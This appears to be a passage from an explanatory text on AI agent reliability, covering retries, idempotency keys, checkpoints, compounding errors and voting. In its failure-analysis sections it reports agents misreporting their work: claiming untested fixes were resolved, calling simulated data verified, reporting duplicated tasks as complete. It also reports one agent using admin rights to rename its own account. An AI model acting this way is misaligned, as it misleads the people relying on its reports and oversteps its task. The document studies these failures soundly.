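Some jobs need only one success. If a programmer has a good set of tests, it hardly matters that the first two versions of a program failed them. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get every refund right. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate runs of the same task. For independent runs, this is

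$$p^k.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, an agent scores 93.6% if it needs to succeed at least once, but only 21.6% if it needs to succeed every time (pass^k). Differences between tasks narrow this gap. In the example with half easy and half hard tasks, the average pass^3 is 37.8%.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the agent $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

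$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Reflexion, a 2023 method, is meant to make the next attempt different. After a failure, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, such as "check the capacity before the price", and the agent starts the task again with the note in its prompt.

Retrying works only if the agent gets a signal that it has failed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original Reflexion experiments used the correct answers to provide this signal. The loop stopped as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. On 100 HotpotQA questions, this procedure raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 59%. When the model had to decide for itself whether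 to change its answer, two rounds of review lowered the score to 43%.

GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems also fell when it reviewed its answers, from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Voting was a better use of extra calls than debate. The majority answer from nine GPT-3.5 responses was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model that also used nine responses.

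*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models at the time struggled to find mistakes but could correct them if someone pointed out where they were.

Those models are now old, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves as they work, as OpenAI did for Operator. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps suggests that a reasoning model can now get a long chain of steps right without outside feedback, although it doesn't show how much of that came from self-correction. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still describe self-correction without outside evidence as unreliable, but they base this on the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence about current models.

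Current models still can't make up for missing information by reasoning. Li added a prompt to reflect after every tool error and tested it on four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. None of them did better, because reflection couldn't provide the missing information about what had happened at the service.

Newer models have clearly improved at looking for such evidence. When a lookup could show what had happened, GPT-4.1 duplicated an action 83% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning.

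### When the first attempt may have worked

After a timeout like the one on the boathouse's booking form, the agent doesn't know whether its first attempt worked.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of a fault matters. They ran each task once normally and once with a single fault. An agent counted as recovering only if it finished the task without omitting or duplicating any action. The table covers four tasks with agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and includes only cases where the agent succeeded in the normal run.

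| When the fault occurred | Recovery by repeating the call | Recovery by checking before repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply arrived | 43% | 75% |

Across all 12 tasks, repeating the call recovered 78% of runs when the fault came before the change, but only 21% when it came after.

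Faults partway through a step were the hardest to recover from because the unfinished work interfered with the next attempt. In one task, an interrupted operation in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, left a lock that blocked further commands. Checking helped only in a cloud task, where the agent could see that a new service was already running and move on. Four tasks are too few to give precise rates, but they show that one retry rule won't suit every kind of fault.

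In the "repeating" runs, the harness automatically resent failed calls. In most runs, Li let the models decide whether to retry, and the best ones did much better. Six leading models usually checked what had happened before retrying, and duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the reply to a completed request was lost.

The instructions in those runs included a one-sentence request that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed it, duplicates in cases that a lookup could settle rose from 4% to 7% for leading models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones. Users can therefore reduce the risk of duplicates by including this request, especially with weaker models.

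When Li added the kind of automatic retry that many software libraries perform by default, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The harness repeated the action before the model learned of the problem, so the model had no chance to check whether the first attempt had worked. Retrying only errors 429 and 503 did not cause this drop, because in these tests the service had never carried out the action when it returned either error.

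### Why checking isn't always enough

A request can also be delayed, in which case retrying it may duplicate the action. Suppose the boathouse deposit is still in a queue when the agent looks it up. The agent finds no payment and pays again, and then the first payment goes through. In Li's tests, leading models duplicated the action in 56% of such cases.

Li proves that no rule based only on checking can rule this out. Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$, and consider two possibilities:

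- The service never carries out the request. To finish the job, the agent has to send it again by some time $t_0 + T$.
- The service carries out the request late, at $t_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is greater than $T$.

Until the agent sends a second request, every lookup returns the same result whether or not the first request took effect. An agent that always finishes the job when the first request failed will therefore repeat the action when the first request succeeded.

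The agent can escape this problem if the service guarantees a maximum delay $\Delta$. It then waits until

$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

before checking, where $\lambda$ is the time that records take to update. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

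### Making repetition harmless

An idempotency key is a unique label that lets a service ignore repeated requests. An agent can safely resend a request with the same key whether the first one failed, succeeded or is still waiting.

When Li changed the services so that every action could have a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Sah and colleagues found a similar effect after lost replies, where recovery rose from 33% when only some services supported keys to 97% when all did.

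Keys also protect against a failure that produces no error message. Sometimes the network delivers one request twice, and the service carries it out twice. Leading models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these cases. An agent could discover the duplicate only after it had happened, so the first request needed a key.

A key prevents duplicates only if it stays the same across attempts. In two of Li's runs, the agent made a new key for its retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both runs produced a duplicate. More often, the agent sent its first request without a key and added one later, which led to a duplicate in 68% of 56 cases. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

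The harness should therefore create a key when the agent first decides on an action, save it, and attach it to every attempt. It also needs a way to tell a retry from a deliberate repeat. Sah and colleagues computed keys from the task and the details of the call, assuming that two identical calls in one task were the same action. Under that rule, a user who wanted to buy two identical £50 gift cards would get only one.

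### Offsetting an action that went wrong

Keys have to be in place beforehand. Once the agent has made an unwanted payment, it may still be able to take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund. Database engineers have used this idea since the 1980s in designs called sagas, which pair each step with another that offsets it. For the party, the pairs might be:

```
book the boathouse    ->  cancel the booking
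pay the deposit       ->  request a refund
email the guests      ->  send a correction
```

If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent books the boathouse and pays the deposit, then learns that no caterer is free. It requests the refund, then cancels the booking.

Compensating for a step doesn't always fully undo it. The boathouse may refuse the refund, and even a successful refund leaves the customer short of money for a few days, so Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later gets it refunded. The agent also has to know that there is a mistake to compensate for. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, it reported the task as complete.

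It is therefore better to leave hard-to-reverse actions until last, and to hold them back where possible. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that keeps outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. An agent using it could write all forty emails, discover from the booking that the date was wrong, and correct the emails before any were sent.

### Going back to a checkpoint

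An agent can undo changes to its own files more reliably. AgentRewind, which Zhuang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, saves a checkpoint before each decision by the model:

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of the files in its workspace. The agent has one tool for listing earlier checkpoints and another for returning to one. Before going back, it writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and context together and adds the note. The harness restores the results of earlier steps from a log, without rerunning their commands.

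To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in order. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement that its work doesn't meet. A run fails if five submissions in a row miss the same requirement.

| What the agent did after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
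|---|---|---|
| Continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Started again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Could return to any checkpoint, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Starting again is close to Reflexion, and it helped here because an outside program identified the failures.

One task shows why going back partway can work better than continuing or starting over. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomy files, then create a catalog without altering six deliberately broken test files. It repaired the library but used the wrong setting for the catalog, which overwrote the six files. It couldn't recreate them exactly when it continued from there. Starting over restored the files but erased its repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before it made the catalog, kept the repairs, chose the right setting and met all ten requirements.

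Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and had agents try each one again from the same point. Agents that could only continue succeeded on 8% of them, while agents that could go back succeeded on 30%.

The harness needs to restore the files and the context together. When it restored only the context, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than when the agent never went back. The restored context no longer matched the files, which had since changed. When the harness restored both but left out the notes, the success rate was 51.2%, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

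These gains may be smaller in ordinary use. MettleBench's checker gave the agent reliable feedback when its work fell short, which is available for few real tasks. The runs also had no limit on steps or tokens, so the three methods may have used different amounts of both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, and starting again lowered it to 70.8%.

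AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a network request, a payment or a change to another company's database. Even within the workspace, it doesn't restore empty folders, most file permissions or the history of a Git repository at the top level.

The harness needs a separate list of outside actions that isn't erased when the agent is restored, so that the agent doesn't pay the boathouse twice. ACRFence, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, keeps a log of irreversible actions for this purpose.

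### Asking a person

If the agent can't find out what happened and can't safely repeat the action, it should ask someone who can find out, perhaps by phoning the boathouse.

When leading models in Li's tests had no way to look up an action's result, they asked a person in 87% of cases and duplicated 13% of actions. When they had a lookup, they usually relied on it and duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that weren't safe to repeat, because the lookup could miss a late request. The person in these tests always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes, so a real person might help less.

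A safety feature can also make an agent less likely to ask a person. One version of Li's harness included a message that it would check before repeating any action. With late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person in 3% of cases, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests that the harness attach keys without telling the model, or report that the outcome is unknown without saying it will check.

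## Why do small errors add up over a long task?

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and sometimes one mistake is enough to ruin the result. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and the task fails unless every step is right. The chance of success is then

$$p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$, an agent would complete the eight necessary steps of the Leeds booking 92% of the time. It would complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task almost never.

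This formula leaves out recovery. If the agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, each step ends up right with probability

$$1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, the chance that a step ends up correct is 0.999, and the chance of completing a hundred-step task rises to $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but the agent repairs nine out of ten of them. On a long task, good checking can therefore help as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Checking helps only with errors that the agent can still repair, so it would not help with a mistake in an invitation already emailed to forty people.

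The formula also gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. With 99.5% accuracy it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and with 99.9% it can finish 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the agent can finish. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that this gain looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions.

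### The average error rate isn't enough

Real errors are rarely spread evenly, and how they are spread can matter as much as the average error rate. In each of these invented cases, a task has 100 steps, the agent gets 1% of steps wrong on average, and any error makes the task fail.

| Pattern of errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% chance of error | 37% |
| Every task has two steps with a 50% chance of error, and the rest are safe | 25% |
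| Half the runs are flawless, and the other half have a 2% chance of error per step | 57% |

Applying $p^n$ to the average accuracy per step can overestimate the success rate when errors are concentrated in a few hard steps, because every run has to get past those steps. It can also underestimate the rate if most errors occur in a few bad runs, since further errors in a run that has already failed don't lower the success rate.

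### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tasks measured by the time a skilled person would need. In this version, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If $T_{50}$ is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

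$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}.$$

To find the length it can complete 80% of the time, set $S(t)$ to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

$$t = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322\,T_{50}.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be under a minute long. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the same agent would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

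Ord found that this curve fit data from METR, a research organization that measures AI agents, about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. The fit is only approximate. A constant failure rate predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they are four to six times shorter.

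The constant-failure-rate model fits people less well. In the same data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took around 12 hours, where the model predicts about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so the gap is larger than the paper suggests.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

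### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that added a second parameter, written here as $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}.$$

When $\kappa = 1$, this is the half-life model. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour $T_{50}$, the two versions give quite different predictions:

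| | Constant rate ($\kappa = 1$) | Falling rate ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Length of task completed 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The figures in the last row are not very reliable under either version. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain", which is unfortunate because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

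A falling failure-rate curve also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes, the other half have a half-life of two hours, and the failure rate stays constant within each task. The agent completes 48% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 23% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 28% because most of its successes are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate therefore appears to fall when the two kinds are combined, even though it is constant within each task.

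Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of curve Ord relied on is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Running each task several times gives more information, and Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate in a reanalysis of METR's repeated runs. However, Zhao still has to assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

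Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. Each 24-step problem was also the first half of a 48-step problem. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

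Lengthening a task can make its existing steps harder, which the formula $p^n$ doesn't account for. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number at step 24 and presented the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. An agent can do something similar by starting afresh from a checked intermediate result. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

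### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, so they supplied the plan themselves. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, it received another word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

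Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate, that would mean an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so later turns were apparently harder than the first. (The first turn is also easier, since it adds a number to zero.)

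Accuracy might have fallen because the record was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers grew, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy.

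A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. This helps when the text contains good examples, but a record full of wrong totals would lead the model to produce more of them.

Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers.

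Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps.

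If any error makes the whole run a failure, self-conditioning makes no difference, because the run has already failed by the time a second error appears. It matters when the agent can still recover, because the mistake it needs to repair also makes it less reliable.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies for models without this protection:

- Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first. However, the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed.
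- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the record helped considerably. This suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. A booking agent that forgot its early steps might forget the guest limit.

The task is artificial, and the model gets no feedback from the environment when a total is wrong. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

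Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and defined a "canonical path" as the set of tool calls that successful runs tended to share. Successful and failed runs stayed equally close to this path for the first half of the run, then separated. A call off the path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, more than doubling the usual rate.

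Lee describes this as a causal mechanism, but some of the effect could come from a common cause. If the boathouse's website is down, an agent may need three unusual calls in a row, and the first doesn't cause the others. An effect of this size would also fade quickly by itself, adding about 5 percentage points to the chance of leaving the path two calls later and about 1 point after three.

Lee found that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path at the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 points. This method requires a record of earlier successes, so it suits a company that processes the same kind of invoice every day better than someone planning one party.

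Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that independent errors are a "useful null model", a baseline to compare real results with. They point to Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

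An average profit would hide this split. A company choosing an agent would want to know how often it breaks down and what its worst runs cost. Chen and colleagues find no general theory that predicts which runs will go wrong.

### A million steps without an error

One way to keep small errors from adding up is to remove almost all of them at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

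MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history, so earlier reasoning can't distract the model. The model returns the next move and the position that results. The harness collects several answers for each move and accepts one as soon as it leads every other answer by $k$ votes.

To see why this works, suppose only two answers compete, and each vote is right with probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins by $k$. The original sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

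$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, each extra vote in the required lead makes the odds of a right answer 99 times better. Over 1,048,575 steps, this gives:

| Required lead | Odds of the right answer at each step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
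| 1 vote | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.011 | 99% |

With a required lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake at each step is about one in a million, so a task with about a million steps should have roughly one mistake. Requiring a lead of four nearly removes the risk and raises the average number of votes per step by only about a third, from 3.06 to 4.08. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

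In the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. That lead was enough because the model's usual error rate was closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This is strong evidence that small errors don't have to add up. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the model never had to plan. The steps also had to be tiny. If a call covered 100 steps at 99% accuracy per step, only 37% of its answers would be entirely right, and the harness would need many more calls before enough answers matched. Someone organizing a party has no such list of steps, and several next actions might be equally good, which would split the vote.

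Voting also depends on errors being mostly independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that they weren't always independent, as some steps produced wrong answers far more often than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Overlong and badly formatted answers were a warning sign, and the error rate rose to around 10% once answers passed about 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discards such answers and requests new ones, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. AutoGPT instead tried to repair badly formatted replies.

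### When the votes agree on the wrong answer

If a model is wrong more than half the time on some step, voting makes errors on that step more likely. With $p = 0.4$, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and an 8% chance when a six-vote lead is required.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of $n$ red pieces must swap places with a row of $n$ blue ones by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. With 13 pieces a side, that is only 195 moves, compared with a million in MAKER. Most moves had almost no errors, but with at least 12 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time.

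These mistakes were mostly copying errors. After choosing a legal move, o4-mini would leave one piece out of a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new board. Each call receives only the current board, so nothing in the next call's input shows that a piece is missing. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Removing the history keeps earlier mistakes from influencing the model, but also removes the information it would need to correct them.

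Their alternative, also called LEAD, first collects several independent answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model predicts the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The harness discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead helps because a missing piece may cause an obvious problem a few moves later, and because a step that is hard to get right at the start of a sequence can be easier in the middle of one.

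The table shows the share of puzzles solved using one call per step, the same method with a required lead of three votes, and LEAD.

| Model and pieces per side | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
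| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved none of the puzzles with 15 pieces a side but 96% of the longer ones with 16. One very hard step in the shorter puzzle can produce that result, but steadily compounding errors can't. The hard steps differed between models, so voting among different models might get past some of them, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting. LEAD's first check can also fail, because a unanimous answer may still be wrong. This happened so often for GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial answers to 70. They could see the problem because they knew the correct solution, but the user of a real agent usually doesn't.

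Some of the difficulty may come from the notation. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that giving each piece its own number would prevent many of the copying errors, but left this for later work. An agent with tools could avoid the problem by writing a short program to update the board or solve the whole puzzle. Both experiments ruled out such tools in order to study the models themselves. It makes sense to give long, repetitive work to ordinary code, and to save voting and looking ahead for decisions that code can't make.

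## Where do failed runs go wrong, and does the agent notice?

Most failed runs go wrong early, and the agent often doesn't act on evidence of its mistake. Researchers learn where runs go wrong and how the agent responds by reading trajectories step by step, since a benchmark score shows only that a run failed.

### Waiting for Alex Turner

TheAgentCompany is a 2025 benchmark that simulates a software company. In one run, an agent based on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. Wang and colleagues reconstructed what happened from the released trajectory.

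The agent had administrator rights in the company's chat program. It opened the user administration page and, instead of looking Alex Turner up, changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, without success. Then it opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and sent a message beginning "Hi Alex". After that it reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

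The agent could have noticed its mistake from the user list, which showed two people called Alex Turner, or from the top of the conversation, which showed Mike Chen's name. A rule against repeating the same waiting message would have ended the run sooner, but it wouldn't have prevented the renaming. Preventing that required a rule that let the agent read the user list but not edit it. Nova Pro is a 2024 model, and a current one might well avoid this mistake.

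### Ninety-five failures

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 88 of them, a team of agents was trying to answer research questions. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did about it.

In those 88 runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run. These were the most common kinds across all 95:

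| What went wrong first | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision, despite adequate information | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or check | 26% |
| A misread or dropped observation | 11% |
| A faulty handoff between agents | 8% |
| A fault in the connection to a tool | 7% |

Agents sometimes made up crude inputs, passing placeholder text such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success. In a fifth of the runs by one system, CaptainAgent, the manager gave its team the wrong task before the real work had started.

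In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), either no agent mentioned this evidence (41 runs) or an agent acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one case, an agent meant to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or data.

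The last result sounds worse than it is. The sample included only failed runs, and the researchers chose faults whose effects lasted until the failure, which excluded any fault that was fully repaired. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. What the agents did instead of removing the fault is more informative.

### Why a new plan often fails too

As mentioned earlier, the new plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief. Suppose the Leeds agent misreads a review and comes to believe that the boathouse takes bookings through a hotel website. An invented run might continue like this:

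| Action | Result | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search the hotel site for "boathouse" | Nothing found | Try other words |
| Search for "riverside venue Leeds" | Nothing found | Try another date |
| Search for 15 March | Nothing found | Contact the hotel site's support desk |

Each result is evidence that the boathouse isn't on the site, but the agent treats it as a problem with the search and makes a new plan that looks like a sensible response. To get out of the loop, it has to question the assumption behind all three plans, for example by opening the boathouse's own website.

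Detecting a loop isn't enough to stop it. Magentic-One, one of the systems in the study, has a lead agent that records progress and flags repetition. Its runs had more flagged problems than CaptainAgent's (41% against 25%), but the loops came back in a different form.

The false belief was often part of the written plan. Human reviewers had marked the decisive mistake in the 88 research runs, but Wang and colleagues traced the fault to an earlier step in 37 of them, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the false belief. Going back to a checkpoint would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

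### What could have caught the faults

For each fault, the study also judged which controls could have both detected it and reached the part of the system it affected. More than one control could apply to a run.

| Control | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| A written goal and limits, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
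| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule that stops a run that is making no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

The most direct control was most often to record sources, which would have blocked many of the fabrications. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a system called HyperAgent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, which draws charts. The agent responsible for testing couldn't operate the chart window, so it described what a user should do and reported that the problem "has been resolved". It added that its output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and ended the task. The task would have stayed open if the harness had required a record of a completed test before accepting the fix as tested.

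Nobody has rerun these tasks with the controls in place, so the percentages are judgments about what might have helped. A judge could notice that evidence is missing and disregard the gap, as the agents did. The judge also needs its own evidence. In one study of models that approve payments, every reliable way of fooling them used a source that the models shared.

The annotations may also be unreliable, because Claude, Anthropic's model, made all of them and no human checked a sample. Claude's choice of the step where a run went wrong was within one step of the human label in 59% of the research runs. The trajectories come from older systems working in sandboxes, so they show little about damage in live systems.

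A simple text search, which didn't rely on Claude's judgment, found that a content filter had crashed the lead agent in 26 of the source collection's 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute 21 of these failures to an agent other than the lead. A developer who trusted those labels might spend weeks improving the web-browsing agent instead of fixing how the harness handles crashes.

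### Early mistakes in coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of 1,794 coding trajectories, 1,184 of which failed. The runs covered 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. A Claude model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

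Three points were marked in each failed run. The table compares the medians for these points with a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository.

| Point in the run | Median | Website run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the decisive error | Step 7 | Step 2 |
| The last chance of recovery passes | Step 12 | Step 6 |
| The first visible sign of failure appears | Step 16 | Step 23 |

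At step 2, the agent ran a command to enter the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the website in the wrong folder. It got an error, "not a git repository", only when it tried to save the work to the repository.

The middle row marks, in hindsight, the point after which the agent never got back on course. Recovery may still have been possible after that point.

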